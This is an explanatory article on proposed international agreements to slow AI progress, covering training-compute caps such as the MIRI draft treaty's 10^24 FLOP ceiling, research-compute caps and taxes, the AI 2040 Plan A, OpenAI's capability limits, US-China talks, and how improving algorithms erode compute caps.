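# What an internationally enforced AI slowdown would restrict

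## What drives AI progress and what an agreement could limit

An internationally enforced AI slowdown is a proposed agreement under which governments, led by the United States and China, would limit how fast artificial intelligence (AI) becomes more capable and check one another's compliance. No such agreement exists, but researchers have published detailed plans for one since late 2025. They fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every kind of mental work, before anyone knows how to control it.

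The plans differ on what to restrict. One would cap the computing power used to train a model and ban much of the research into better methods. Another would let computing power grow but limit improvements in methods. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has proposed a limit on how capable AI can become. The plans differ because AI improves through several inputs at once, and limiting one leaves the others free to grow.

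### Chips, training and algorithms

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers known as weights. These models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A computer, not a programmer, sets the weights during a training run. The network makes predictions about a mass of data (text, images, computer code), and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Further rounds, known as post-training, then train the model to follow instructions and complete tasks.

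A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. A leak would therefore give a secret project the results of years of someone else's work.

Inference is running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Most inference serves customers, but AI companies now also use AI agents to write code and run experiments that help develop new models. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, ranks this development work as the riskiest kind of inference in its *ai 2040 transparency plan*, and would confine it to the closely watched data centres where training takes place.

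Training and inference both run on specialised chips. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) *Summary* of the draft by Scher and colleagues, who work there, the American company NVIDIA designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and training a leading model takes thousands of chips.

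Training runs are usually measured in total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. This is an amount, like kilometres travelled, not a speed. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second (about the speed of an H100), running at 40% of that speed in practice, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. According to an estimate that MIRI cites, GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025.

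Developers use research compute for the final training run and for the experiments and failed attempts that come before it. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the Substack writer felipecalerof puts the final run at about a tenth of the total, based mainly on an estimate for one company in one year.

Much of the remaining nine tenths goes into finding better algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns and computes. Two training runs with the same FLOP can produce very different models if one uses a better network design, a better way of scoring answers, or cleaner data. Scher and colleagues point out that this is why a model trained at a given scale today is much more capable than one trained at that scale a few years ago.

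### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two influences in a single quantity, effective compute:

E = C × A

Here C is the FLOP a training run uses, and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to a reference date, when A equals 1. If A is 3, one operation now achieves what three achieved then. A developer who uses ten times the compute with methods three times as efficient raises effective compute thirtyfold. Improvements in data usually count towards A.

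Most of the trouble with limiting only one input follows from the formula. If an agreement freezes C and the methods become three times as efficient while it is in force, effective compute still triples. To hold E level, the parties would have to cut the permitted C to a third of its starting value, and keep cutting for as long as the methods improved. Under a looser agreement that let C rise by half each year, E would triple annually if A doubled each year, and few people would call that a slowdown. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting a technical body revise its FLOP thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

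E is only a rough guide, though. Some methods show their advantage only in large runs, so A varies with scale. The formula also leaves out the gains from letting a finished model work longer on a problem. Finally, E measures what goes into a model, and how much a dangerous model would need is unknown. Scher and colleagues give this as their reason for setting low thresholds.

### What to limit, and how to judge a limit

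An agreement could limit compute (C) by restricting chips, training runs or the compute used for research. It could limit algorithmic progress (A) by restricting research into algorithms. It could instead set a maximum capability level for models and let developers use any mix of inputs within that limit. Or it could restrict deployment by limiting who may use finished models, for what purposes and how much.

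felipecalerof distinguishes caps, taxes and conditional regulation, and argues that the choice between the first two depends on how the harm arises. A cap suits a danger that appears suddenly past some threshold, such as a model that escapes control. For harm that grows smoothly with use, such as job losses, a tax is a better fit because it prices out the least valuable uses and lets the rest continue. However, a tax slows development less over time, because developers become willing to pay more as AI becomes more useful.

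Any limit, whatever its target and instrument, should be judged by whether the parties can check compliance, what burdens it imposes, and what activity escapes it.

The first requirement for any limit is that it can be checked, because the United States and China do not trust each other and each would want evidence that does not depend on the other's word. This favours limits on computing power, since large data centres are hard to hide and few factories make the chips. Limits on training methods would be harder to check because one researcher may be able to remember a better method without writing it down.

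A restriction can block useful AI systems along with dangerous ones. felipecalerof gives the example of a ban on new data centres, which would also hold back weaker models that do useful work and specialised, low-risk systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Leakage is the progress that continues despite the limit. Developers may shift their effort to whatever input remains unrestricted, for example by trying to raise A when C is capped. A government may run a covert project with hidden chips. Leakage can also occur after a restriction ends, when developers use everything that accumulated while it was in force.

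### Slowdown, pause and halt

A slowdown lets capabilities keep rising at a limited rate. A pause stops the rise for a time, and a halt stops it indefinitely. felipecalerof treats slowing and pausing as differing only in degree, but argues that a short pause can achieve nothing or even do slight harm.

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful models. One argument is that chips and methods would keep improving during such a pause, creating an overhang of unused capacity that would let developers make a larger jump than before once the ban lifted. Safety work, on this argument, is most useful when AI is already close to the dangerous level, because researchers can then experiment on something like the real problem and use strong AI to help. felipecalerof calls this period the critical window.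 A pause that ended before the window opened would only postpone it, and if the rebound were still under way when the window arrived, capabilities would pass through it faster than they would have without a pause. A slowdown that started before the window and lasted throughout would make it longer.

This depends on knowing roughly where the window is. felipecalerof concedes that a pause could be better if the harm comes suddenly, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation takes so long that only a complete stop would allow enough time.

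The case against an indefinite halt is mostly about how long treaties last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and that the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. It adds that a covert project makes more relative progress the longer everyone else is stopped, and that better chips and methods will eventually make dangerous training possible on ordinary academic equipment. Supporters of a halt doubt that the extra capability gained during a slowdown would make AI safer. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose reaction appears in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people who work on the problem alongside AIs to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. The choice between a halt and a slowdown therefore depends on how durable an agreement would be and how much stronger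 AI would help in making AI safe.

### The main proposals

The MIRI agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, is a draft treaty for a halt. It would prohibit training runs that use more than a fixed amount of FLOP, gather all but small groups of chips into monitored facilities, and restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Existing AI applications would stay available. Scher and colleagues say the halt might have to last decades. They believe the measures would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted them in 2025, but warn that later advances could weaken them.

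AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a year-by-year scenario meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. Its Plan A, a "verified slowdown" as quoted in Axios' *First look* at the scenario, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies keep training new models in data centres that two governments audit, under a capability ceiling that the governments raise together. The plan directly limits the rate of algorithmic progress and makes nearly all research public, but not the model weights. It also stops large-scale research for about six months in 2029 and pauses development in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most capable humans.

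Plan S, an alternative in the same scenario, is an indefinite halt that would ban AI research requiring large amounts of computing. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* likens it to MIRI's proposal. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S but expects it to be unstable.

The label "Plan A" comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by the political will they require. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for safety work, the same length of delay as in *AI 2040*. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. Plan E is the case where hardly anyone is trying. The ranking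 is more about how much time each level of cooperation could provide than about which input to restrict.

felipecalerof's own proposal centres on research compute. Each company would face a yearly cap on it and a rising tax as it approached the cap, with a separate limit on individual training runs so that nobody could pour the whole allowance into one enormous model. A company that showed it could manage faster progress safely would receive a larger allowance. A second tax, on the use of the most capable models, would address unemployment.

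On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading companies would agree on the limits, demonstrate their safeguards before crossing each one, and loosen them as confidence in safety techniques grew. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's proposal targets capability directly. Because it is addressed to companies, it lacks the provisions for inspections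 between states that take up much of the MIRI draft and Plan A.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed to much less. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel between their countries for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish basic guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

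A rule about military decisions governs one use of finished models and doesn't restrict development, so a country could follow it fully while training larger models as fast as it could build data centres. Trump has rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Just before the summit, the US government acted alone to restrict computing power by tightening its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, BigGo Finance reports. Such export controls hold back a rival, whereas a slowdown agreement would bind both countries.

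The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30, 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could help verify a later limit, but the announced subjects include no cap on computing power, research or capability.

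MIRI has sketched how governments might get from talks like these to a treaty. Both countries would first track their own chips and promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits that each can verify only after taking these steps. The September agreement provides the channel, but neither government has announced a shared count of chips or advance notice of training runs.

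## Caps on training runs and on research computing

The simplest limit on computing power is a government cap on the number of FLOP used in a single training run. A broader cap would cover all the computing power that a company uses to develop AI, including experiments that never lead to a product.

### The thresholds in the MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer who wants to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first give the agreement's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site, and both must approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Anyone may do a training run below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission.

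The agreement lets people keep using existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but limits further training of any such model to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 of these models by mid-2025. Many of those developers published the weights, so no treaty could take the models out of circulation. The agreement also allows exemptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, and an exempt run could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

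Outside monitored facilities, nobody may keep a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by a fast network, or working together on one job.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had earlier proposed the same 10^24 FLOP ceiling, with regulation starting at 10^21 FLOP and a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. It would ban possessing and using models above the ceiling, as well as developing them. Taken literally, that would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on the market. The MIRI agreement avoids this problem by treating old models separately.

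### The reasons for the numbers

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and afterwards it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that total training FLOP is the next best measure because developers can estimate it before starting, outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips, and it corresponds closely to cost and roughly to capability.

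Choosing the ceiling involves a lot of guesswork. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past experiments, predict how a model's errors in guessing the next piece of text shrink as training FLOP increases. But researchers can't use a lower error rate to predict when a model will be able to carry out AI research unaided. The formulas also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI describes the 10^24 FLOP ceiling as a gamble that this much computing, with the methods available when the agreement starts, is too little to train a superintelligence. It is also betting that illicit research won't improve methods so much that 10^22 FLOP becomes enough.

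Given this uncertainty, MIRI prefers to set the ceiling too low rather than too high, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. The ceiling is slightly below the training compute of two open-weight models that were near the state of the art in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 (3 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24 FLOP). MIRI did not think that year's models were dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological weapons. MIRI also expected any agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, by which time better methods would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than it was in 2025.

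Scher and colleagues point out that arms-control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The MIRI agreement is milder in this respect, since nobody would have to delete a model.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is nevertheless far below what leading companies use now. The largest known training runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the ceiling. Developers seldom publish these figures, and the largest runs today are probably bigger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The cap would limit new models to less than a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

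The lower threshold would affect more people. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 run at around a million dollars, which implies roughly $10,000 for a run of 10^22. Hobbyists are unlikely to spend that much by accident, which is what MIRI intends. But a university group or a start-up could easily plan an experiment of that size, and would then need written permission from two governments.

### What 16 chips can do

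The limit on unmonitored clusters makes it slow to break the training cap in secret. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format for training. Suppose that 16 of them run at 50% utilisation, meaning half their maximum speed:

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about two weeks

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

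Scher and colleagues give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. The agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a whole operation, so using 8-bit arithmetic speeds up training but doesn't increase the number of operations a developer is allowed. On either assumption, someone with 16 hidden chips could soon enter the monitored band but would need years to pass the ceiling. MIRI notes that a two-year training run would be unprecedented and that the authorities might detect it.

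The table applies the 16-bit calculation to other amounts of training.

| Training FLOP | Rule or model at this scale | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Regulation begins under Miotti's treaty | 35 hours |
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins under the MIRI agreement | 2 weeks |
| 10^23 | Limit on further training of older models under the MIRI agreement | 5 months |
| 10^24 | Ban under both treaties | 4 years |
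| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 12 years |
| 5 × 10^26 | Largest known runs of late 2025 | 1,980 years |

The chip limit protects the 10^24 ceiling, which 64 chips could reach in one year. The limit may look stricter than necessary because, as the last row shows, 64 chips would take about 50 years to match one of the largest runs of 2025, even with methods ten times as efficient.

These times may well be too short, because the calculation counts only arithmetic. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that memory speed and the connections between chips also limit what a cluster can train. They would keep FLOP as the main trigger and use these other measures for secondary checks, because they are too complex and variable to give a clear threshold.

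A lower chip limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and MIRI concedes that the authorities probably could not monitor the 16-chip limit reliably. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to train a superintelligence, one H100 could do it in a little over two days, and no practical chip limit would prevent this.

### What a run cap counts badly

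Training FLOP is a rough guide to danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that some models trained with a lot of compute may be of little concern, while some trained with much less could pose significant risks. Exemptions can cover the harmless large models. The dangerous small ones are a bigger problem, because developers can improve a model in several ways that add little or no training FLOP.

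Reinforcement learning is one example. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts problems, a grading program scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. The MIRI agreement counts this as training, so the cap applies to it. But one FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one FLOP of pretraining. MIRI says researchers understand the effect of pretraining FLOP fairly well and are much less certain about the later stages. A cap based on experience with pretraining could therefore be too loose.

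Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce a huge number of attempts, which is inference, so a cap that counted only the computation used to adjust the weights would miss much of the total. Negotiators would also have to decide whether successive rounds of training on the same model count together toward the cap.

Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Developers use an existing model to write text, code or worked solutions, and train a new model on the results. Better data can make the new model more capable without increasing its training FLOP, and that total does not include the computing used to produce the data. The MIRI agreement's list of approved methods covers the generation and selection of data, so inspectors could refuse a run that relied on a new technique. They would have no grounds to do so under a treaty that capped only FLOP.

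In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. The small model acquires part of the large one's ability with much less computing than learning the same things from raw data would take. Under the MIRI agreement, older models above the ceiling would remain available to imitate, so a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP could be considerably better than one would expect from that amount of computing. Imitation alone rarely produces a model much better than the original, though, so distillation mostly reduces the computing needed for existing capabilities.

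Increased computing at inference may be the most serious gap, because a run cap does not cover it. Without any change to its weights, a model can spend longer on a problem or produce many solutions and choose among them, and several copies can divide up the work. According to *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), with some methods extra computing helps only up to the largest amount that the model used on a single task during training. With other methods, performance keeps improving far beyond that point, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

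Some current models show compute extrapolation, and Tillman expects the effect to grow as developers get better at coordinating many agents on one task. Compute extrapolation also makes safety testing much harder, since a tester with a small budget may never see what a model can do with a large one. Scher and colleagues recognised in 2025 that inference might make large training runs less important and so weaken the agreement they proposed. Closing the gap would require restricting how people use existing models.

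Developers might also try to evade a run cap, for instance by spreading training across many small sites. The limit on unmonitored clusters is partly meant to prevent this.

How much these gaps matter depends on when the cap begins. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that can do a large part of AI research, because a later agreement would have to control inference as well. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives the end of 2028 as a median estimate for the full automation of AI research. If he is right, there is little time. If a training cap took effect after full automation, companies could obey it and still have their existing models search for better methods day and night.

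### Capping all research compute

A cap on single runs also lets a company do as many smaller runs as it likes. With 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, a 10^24 FLOP run takes less than six hours, so a company could complete more than 1,500 of them in a year and test a different idea in each. The MIRI agreement prevents this by requiring approval for every such run and restricting the research itself. Without these two requirements, a run cap would slow the search for better methods much less.

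It would still have some effect, because certain methods work only in large models. felipecalerof gives the example of training models to reason step by step. This would have achieved little with a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, so experiments at that scale would not have revealed the method's value.

felipecalerof's yearly cap on each company's research compute would slow the search more directly, since final training runs use only about a tenth of the total by the estimate for one company. felipecalerof calls such a cap the closest thing to a speed brake. The slowdown would probably be smaller than the cut in computing, because researchers would give up their least promising experiments first.

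The design combines a cap with a tax that starts below it. As an illustration, suppose each company may use at most 10^27 FLOP a year for research. The tax starts at 2 × 10^26, so small companies pay nothing, and the rate rises more and more steeply towards the cap. A company at 9 × 10^26 would pay far more tax on its next experiment than one at 3 × 10^26, and would run it only if it expected a large benefit. As methods improve, companies will be willing to pay more for the same amount of computing, so research computing can grow somewhat under the tax until it reaches the cap.

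The separate limit on single runs might be 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the yearly allowance. felipecalerof includes this limit partly because the cap on research would take time to work. Companies would still have the methods they had already found, and a larger run would immediately give them a more capable model.

To earn a higher cap, a company would submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. This would give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety research. It would also bring back a difficulty that felipecalerof hoped to avoid. Experts disagree about what the main risks are and what protection would be enough, which is one argument for general caps over conditional rules. Whoever approves a safety case has to decide both questions. Under an international agreement, approval would also give one country's company an advantage, so the other government would probably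 demand a say.

The limits would change over time. felipecalerof suggests either a schedule fixed in advance, which the authorities could override, or automatic triggers that tighten the limits when measurements pass a threshold. Possible measurements include how much AI is raising researchers' productivity and what share of a company's computing goes to AI systems working on its research. The cap should keep progress slow enough for tests to catch dangerous capabilities as they emerge.

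### Deciding what counts as research

A final training run is one large, continuous job, while research consists of thousands of separate jobs, many of which look like other kinds of work. For example, a company may use the same model on the same chips to answer customers in the morning and to write code for its researchers in the afternoon.

felipecalerof proposes a general principle: computing counts as research if the company controls it and the results benefit its research in some way. This covers synthetic data and failed runs. It also covers the money a company spends on using another firm's models, so a company could not get around its limit by renting AI researchers from a competitor. Internal use for other purposes, such as the company's own accounts, is harder to place. The words "in some way" could also stretch a long way, since companies learn from how customers use their products.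 If every customer conversation that later helped to improve a model counted as research, the cap would restrict ordinary business too.

felipecalerof would measure the total in FLOP, because spending and chip-hours are easier to manipulate and would affect companies unevenly. Companies already track closely how they use their computing, and regulators could rely on those records. As a rough check, they could subtract the computing used for customers from everything the company owns. That check fails if a company labels its research as customer service. The limit on single runs provides some protection, since a very large training run is harder to pass off as something else.

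Company records may be enough for a national regulator that can demand documents and punish fraud. The American and Chinese governments would have less reason to trust records from each other's companies, and would want evidence from the chips themselves. The tax would also work less well between countries, because a government that taxes its own state laboratory can return the money as funding. An international agreement would therefore have to rely mainly on the hard cap.

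Another weakness of limits on individual companies, which felipecalerof acknowledges, is that they restrain only the leaders. Smaller companies can keep growing until they reach the same cap, and methods spread between companies through publications and other channels. If the number of companies at the cap rose from two to ten, total research could increase fivefold. Slowing the whole field might therefore require a cap on the field's total, along with rules that treat related companies as one. Governments would then have to divide that total among companies and countries.

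### Reserving computing power for customers

Kokotajlo suggests a simpler rule under which a company might have to use 80% of its computing to serve customers and could use at most 20% for research and development. Rodriguez and Cox list the proposal among measures that people working on policy could pursue before a full agreement. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

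A fixed share avoids the argument over how many FLOP are safe. It also fits Kokotajlo's wider view that AI companies should automate other kinds of work before their own. Under this rule, most new chips would go towards making existing AI available to more people.

But limiting research to a share of a company's computing does not cap the amount. A company with a million chips could use 200,000 for research, and if it grew to two million chips, it could use 400,000. Research computing would be smaller than without the rule but could still grow as fast as the company could find customers. To hold it steady while total computing doubled, governments would have to cut the research share from 20% to 10%. Like felipecalerof's cap, the rule also depends on distinguishing research from serving customers. A customer might be an AI developer that uses the service to design its next model, so part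 of the 80% could go into research at another company.

### Stopping all new training

The strictest limit on training is a complete stop, while existing models stay in use. Plan A begins this way. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China publicly declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily pauses all new training runs. Data centres would probably have to show that they were running only inference. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* also says existing systems remain in use while the agreement constrains new training.

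Under a complete stop, nobody has to estimate the FLOP in a run, decide whether several runs belong together or judge whether an experiment is research. Inspectors need to establish only whether a chip is training a model or running one. Governments could therefore agree on a stop before settling the details of a lasting system, which suits Plan A, in which a long negotiation follows the stop. The stop could not cover every small run on a home computer, so in practice it would apply to large data centres, which Rodriguez and Cox estimate hold about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI.

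A stop would also block a lot of harmless work. Hospitals would have to wait for better diagnostic models, and developers could not retrain a model to correct a security flaw or add knowledge of recent events, though they could still give it new documents and change the software around it. This burden might be acceptable for the roughly six months expected under Plan A, but it would grow if negotiations took longer. By contrast, the MIRI agreement, which might last for decades, allows small runs and grants exemptions.

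An overhang would build up even during a stop, since researchers could work out new methods on paper and factories would keep making chips. But under Plan A, companies would return to training under audits and a capability ceiling, so they could not use the whole overhang at once. If the negotiations failed, the two governments would have to choose between extending the stop and letting an even faster race begin.

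## How fast better algorithms weaken a compute cap

How long a cap on training compute stays useful depends mainly on how fast developers learn to get more capability from each operation. Published estimates of that rate vary widely, mostly between 1.5× and 60× a year, partly because they measure different things. AI systems that do research may already be raising the rate.

### Compute-equivalent gain

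Researchers express the value of a new method as its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = FLOP needed with the old method ÷ FLOP needed with the new method

The gain from a better algorithm is the compute the old method needs to train a model to a given level of performance, divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP and the new one takes 10^22, the gain is 3. Most studies measure performance by loss, the model's error in predicting the next piece of text.

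*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. That is an efficiency gain of nearly 3× a year, or about 22,000× over the period. The 3× figure became a common assumption, and Scher and colleagues cite it in the MIRI agreement.

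The analysis assumed that a method brings the same gain in small and large runs. But the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. If some methods worked better in larger runs, their growing advantage would have looked like a steady flow of new methods.

### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by experiment. The researchers started with a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and replaced its parts with older versions one at a time. Most of these changes made little difference. An older formula for the network's artificial neurons raised the compute needed by 17%, and an older way of marking word order raised it by 44%. No single change raised it as much as fourfold. Four improvements together made training only 1.3× more efficient, although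 multiplying their separate gains would give 3.4×.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with its main predecessor, the LSTM, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory. The Transformer was six times as efficient at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating both trends to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their estimate of the frontier in 2025, they projected that the Transformer would be 846 times as efficient as the LSTM.

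The gain from one other change depended strongly on scale. Developers had been using most of their additional compute to enlarge their networks, until researchers showed in 2022 that they should increase network size and training data in equal proportion. Following this "Chinchilla" rule saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but reduces the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of nearly 10.

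Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 for a developer whose training runs grew with the frontier. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 91% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the gain at only 155× for a developer whose runs stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency at that scale doubled about every 13 months, compared with every seven months at the frontier. Nearly all of the 155× came from switching to the Transformer, so a developer who already used it would have seen much slower progress.

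Even 155× may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues mention a gain of only about 20× at 10^18 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes rates of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier from the work of Gundlach and colleagues. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer, total perhaps 10×.

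The measured gain also depends on which older model is used as the baseline. If a developer trains the same Transformer design with more compute each year, its efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an earlier Transformer that is less efficient by the same factor at every scale. A compute cap would end this apparent progress immediately, because it comes entirely from larger training runs.

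The study's main weakness is that its experiments were small. None used more than about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, so the results for the frontier extrapolate a trend by five orders of magnitude or more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the dependence on scale might change over that range.

Later work on mixture-of-experts models supports the general finding, though. These models contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2×. Forethought cites two papers that found larger gains. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain increases with compute.

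### Better data and reinforcement learning

These measurements are all of pretraining loss, but much recent progress has come from elsewhere. Training models with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering probably brought the largest single improvement of the last few years. Nobody has measured how that improvement varies with compute.

Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend strongly on scale, because a model has to solve a problem occasionally before training can reward its successes, and small models level off at a lower level of performance than large ones. This would be hard to test cleanly. Much of the value of reinforcement learning probably lies in helping models with tasks unlike those they trained on, and researchers have no agreed measure of that. Reinforcement learning also comes after several other stages of training, each of which affects the result.

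Better data may matter just as much. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled model that kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the training compute. It also notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Its best guess for all improvements together, including data and the later stages of training, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

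Other summaries vary almost as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes estimates from 3× to 60×.

Some of the fastest rates of algorithmic progress measure the fall in compute needed to reproduce abilities that larger models already have. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) studied models without long reasoning and found that the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. At the frontier, shared improvements in algorithms contributed only a 7.5× gain, while compute grew almost 5,000×. Under a cap, developers could still distil the best existing models, so progress might be fast at first and then slow as capped models approached the abilities of the originals.

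A few methods might even favour capped developers. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that removing poor text from training data helps small runs but harms very large ones.

### How long a cap would last

If the MIRI agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP began with runs of 5 × 10^26 at the frontier, a developer who obeyed it could match them once methods had become 500 times as efficient. If efficiency multiplies by r each year, the time in years is

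t = log 500 ÷ log r

At 3× a year, this takes about 5.7 years. If efficiency doubles every 13 months, it takes about 9.7 years.

Governments could lower the cap to offset better algorithms, and *The Closing Window* recommends this where dangerous training would otherwise fit under it. But they could not lower it forever, because an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could exceed a cap of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks.

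| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Years until a 10^24 run matches a 5 × 10^26 run | Years until an equally strict ceiling falls to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | Best guess including data and later training | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 3× | Older estimate for pretraining | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 1.9× (doubling every 13 months) | Pretraining at a fixed 10^18 FLOP | 9.7 | 7.2 |
| 1.5× | Lower estimate for pretraining at small scale | 15.3 | 11.4 |

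All of these figures extrapolate past rates. Developers achieved those rates with growing amounts of compute, few legal restrictions on research and mostly human researchers. An agreement made now might change all three conditions.

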